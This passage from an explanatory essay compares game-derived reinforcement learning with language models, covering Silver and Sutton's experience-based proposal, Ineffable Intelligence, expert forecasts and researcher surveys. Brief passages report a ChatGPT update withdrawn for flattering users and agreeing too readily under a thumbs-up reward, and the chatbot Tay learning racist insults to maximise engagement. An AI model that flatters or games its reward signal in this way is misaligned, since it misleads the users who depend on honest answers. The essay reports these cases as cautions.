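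AlphaGo found a new move in a game that people had invented, but Hassabis thinks true invention would mean devising a game as deep and elegant as Go. No program can score a game's depth or elegance. GPT-5 wrote dozens of working games for GameSmith, but people would have to play them for years to find out whether any of them was deep.

### Rewards from the world instead of a game

Silver and Sutton want to keep trial and error but replace the game's score with "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the agent acts. An agent that teaches Spanish, for example, could learn from its students' exam results instead of an expert's opinion of its lesson plans.

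The user's satisfaction would adjust the reward formula, as in their sketch of a fitness agent, so a little human judgement would steer a lot of independent learning.

Silver and Sutton propose three other changes. Agents would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting years, not from separate conversations. They would act through more than text, for instance by operating a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm. They would also test their reasoning against the world. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such explanations by running experiments, but an agent that only imitates human reasoning can't get past them.

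Of the five features of structure, this plan gives up fixed rules, the closed set of moves and the matched opponent, and keeps a looser form of automatic score. The difficulty is the fifth feature, easy repetition. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million graded answers. A tutor with 1,000 students who each sit four exams a year would need 1,325 years to collect as many results. With a million students it would need about 16 months, so a company with a popular product might manage it. But each result would reflect months of lessons, and the agent would have to work out which lessons had helped.

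Silver and Sutton accept that real experience is slow: nobody can complete a drug trial overnight. They suggest that this might usefully slow down AI that improves itself. Their partial remedy is a learned model of the world, which a health assistant could use to predict how advice to join a gym would affect someone's heart rate and sleep. MuZero planned with a learned model, which worked very well in Go but less well in Atari games, and a person's life is harder to predict than either.

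User satisfaction is a risky signal too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that users gave those ratings before they had seen whether the advice worked. But people tend to rate an answer as soon as they read it, so an agent will get plenty of feedback that doesn't reflect whether its advice worked.

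### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver is now testing a more radical version of the idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe his planned "superlearner", which would discover everything from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. They are partners at Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Ineffable Intelligence.

Kahn reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round ever. In June it chose Google Cloud for its computing power, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described the company as having "no product". By September it had hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders. Journalists had reported no research results by then, which isn't surprising for such a young company but means that nobody can yet judge the approach by what it has produced.

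Three of the six worked on AlphaStar, the best-known case of the problem Ineffable faces. Without human games to learn from, AlphaStar played worse than StarCraft's easiest built-in opponent. A superlearner would need another way to find its first successes.

Ineffable's answer may be to build easier worlds first. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", and Fast AI Jobs lists a software engineering job at Ineffable titled *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. If so, the company would be restoring much of the structure that the 2025 essay proposed to leave behind.

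Sutton and his coauthor argued together for learning from experience, but they may now disagree about whether that experience can be artificial. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed believe the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep correcting itself as it goes, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

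### Doubts about games and doubts about language models

People who say that AI is on the wrong track may mean games or language models, and those doubts don't always go together.

"Games are a very, very unusual thing," Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine in 2018, adding that he wasn't sure AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily. His main reason was that games have simple goals. A chess program only has to win, while a self-driving car has to deliver its passenger, obey the law and weigh the value of human life when something goes wrong. He recalled Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot whose goal was to engage people and which learned that racist insults did this best. All the successes had also come in settings that a computer could simulate perfectly, and Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots, said in the same article that simulations miss the details of touch a robot needs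 to screw on a bottle cap.

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get a system to any level of skill at a game through unlimited practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He would instead measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. His warning against overestimating game-playing programs is consistent with his running ARC-AGI-3, a test made of games, because agents can't practise those games beforehand.

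Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who long led AI research at Meta, is sceptical of both language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Around the time of the Lee Sedol match, he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from unlabelled data was most of the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry. He objects that reinforcement learning takes far too many attempts. He would rather have a system learn to predict the world, largely from video, and use those predictions to plan. Reinforcement learning would only correct the system when a plan fails. Hassabis also wants systems to plan with a world model, so the two are closer on this point than their views on language models suggest.

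LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a formula. If each step of an answer has a chance e of going wrong, and no mistake can be undone, the chance that n steps are all correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-step answer is almost never right. This calculation assumes that mistakes can't be undone, but a coding agent that runs its program will see the error message and can try again. If it repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right rises to 90%.

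Silver shares LeCun's doubt about language models but has far more faith in reinforcement learning than LeCun does. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* lists others who think current models will hit a limit. One is Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and thinks AI will remain limited until it can learn continuously, as people do. Karpathy, by contrast, considers a language model the right place to start.

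| Researcher | View of methods from games | View of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Search and planning are critical | Gemini's model of the world is critical too |
| Silver | Trial and error is the right foundation | Too dependent on human knowledge |
| Sutton | Trial and error, but in the real world | About a quarter of intelligence |
| LeCun | Planning is useful, trial and error much less so | The wrong foundation |
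| Chollet | Skill after unlimited practice proves little | Not enough when only scaled up |
| Karpathy | A misstep | The right foundation, but still incomplete |

### Predictions and outcomes

Experts have misjudged this field in both directions. *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech article from SMARTmania, describes a 2014 prediction by Rémi Coulom, who had introduced the kind of tree search that the best Go programs used. He said it would take perhaps ten years for a computer to beat a professional at Go without a head start, but it took about a year and a half.

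The table compares this and later forecasts with the position in autumn 2026.

| Forecast | What happened | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Coulom, 2014: Go will take perhaps ten more years | AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015 | Yes, wrong |
| LeCun, 2016: learning from unlabelled data is the bulk of intelligence, reinforcement learning the cherry | Today's leading agents start with pretraining, but reinforcement learning has become a large second stage | Mostly right so far |
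| Domingos, 2018: AlphaZero's ideas may not generalise readily | The trained programs didn't transfer, but researchers adapted the methods to proofs and code | Partly right |
| Ilya Sutskever, 2018: self-play and other ways of using a lot of computing power will matter more and more | Computing power did, but self-play has a small part in the published training of leading agents | Half right |
| Silver and colleagues, 2021: trial and error for reward could produce general intelligence | Nobody has built a general agent this way without pretraining | No |
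| LeCun, 2023: errors pile up, so language models can't stay correct over long answers | Agents finish many software tasks that take people hours | Wrong in its strong form |
| Subbarao Kambhampati, 2024: language models can't plan by themselves | Models with further reinforcement learning can solve many planning problems | Wrong, if such models count |
| Silver and Sutton, 2025: experience will dwarf human data | Practice on checkable tasks has grown, but agents still start from human text | No |
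| Karpathy, 2025: agents need about a decade to work like an employee | Coding has moved quickly, other work less so | No |
| Hassabis, 2026: general AI could arrive within a few years | Too early to tell | No |

Domingos said only that he wasn't sure, so his view is hard to refute. He was right if he meant that a program trained on chess would be no use elsewhere. If he meant the method, AlphaProof is a fair counterexample. But DeepMind had to add a language model and millions of translated problems, so he may still have been right to doubt that the method would transfer "readily".

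Sutskever's forecast is also too broad to grade easily. He suggested that systems might learn conversation by talking to themselves. Small experiments have since tried this, but ChatGPT learned to converse from human text and human ratings. Sutskever later left OpenAI and started a company to look for approaches beyond current language models.

Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his group tested models on puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them, and almost none when the researchers disguised the same puzzles with unfamiliar words. In September 2024, an early version of o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Kambhampati regards models like o1 as a different kind of system because of their extra training, and by that definition he wasn't wrong. But anyone who took him to mean that language models were a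 dead end for agents would have been badly misled. His forecast failed partly because the extra training was large-scale reinforcement learning, which Silver and Sutton had long argued for.

Karpathy's own work has changed faster than he seemed to expect. In October 2025 he thought agents lacked too many abilities to replace an employee. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his programming by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December. His ten-year estimate could still be right, because an employee does more than write code.

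These ten forecasts overrepresent bold claims by famous researchers, because people remember those and forget cautious ones. The forecasts about general AI are the ones still unsettled, so none of these researchers has a track record on that question.

### What surveys asked

Surveys avoid relying on a few famous voices, but they have rarely asked researchers about routes to general AI. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did so in 2012 and 2013, when they asked 549 people which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. The 170 who replied could choose several. Cognitive science came first with about 48%, and large datasets got 36%. Neural networks, the approach that came to dominate the field, got 40%. Reinforcement learning, one of the main ingredients of that approach, wasn't on the list.

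The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, included a newer survey in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds worked at universities, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

Given the wording, this figure shows little more than doubt that scaling alone is enough, though commentators often cite it as a rejection of language models. Silver, LeCun and someone who wants to add formal logic could all have given the same answer for incompatible reasons. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reasoning models like o1, which were only months old when the report came out. The respondents chose to take part, and university researchers may know less than company staff about the newest systems, though they also have less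 money at stake.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of this kind, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when AI would reach various milestones and how much slower progress would have been with half the computing power, data or funding. They didn't ask whether agents need games, simulators or automatic scores, so the survey doesn't show which route to general agents researchers expect to work.

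### Companies and careers

Most of the researchers in this debate have a stake in the answer. Hassabis, who concludes that general AI will need both, runs the company that made AlphaGo and sells Gemini. Silver and Sutton each have a company devoted to learning from experience. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* lists AMI Labs, linked to LeCun, as a rival of Silver's company, Ineffable. It also quotes Silver comparing the breakthrough he hopes for with Darwin's. Chollet cofounded ARC Prize and Ndea, a company pursuing an alternative to scaling up language models.

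This doesn't make any of them insincere. Silver defended reinforcement learning for many years before he had a company to fund, and people usually start companies because they already believe in an idea. But a founder has reasons to sound more certain than the evidence allows, and he now has a lot to lose by changing his mind.

Investment is even weaker evidence than a founder's opinion. If success would multiply an investor's money a hundredfold, a 2% chance of success would double it on average. Ineffable's backers could therefore think that Silver will very probably fail and still be right to invest.

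Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Silver and Sutton built their careers on reinforcement learning, yet they concede that agents from the game era did not progress from solving closed problems to solving open-ended ones. Karpathy, who helped build game-like environments at OpenAI, had little to gain from calling that period a misstep.
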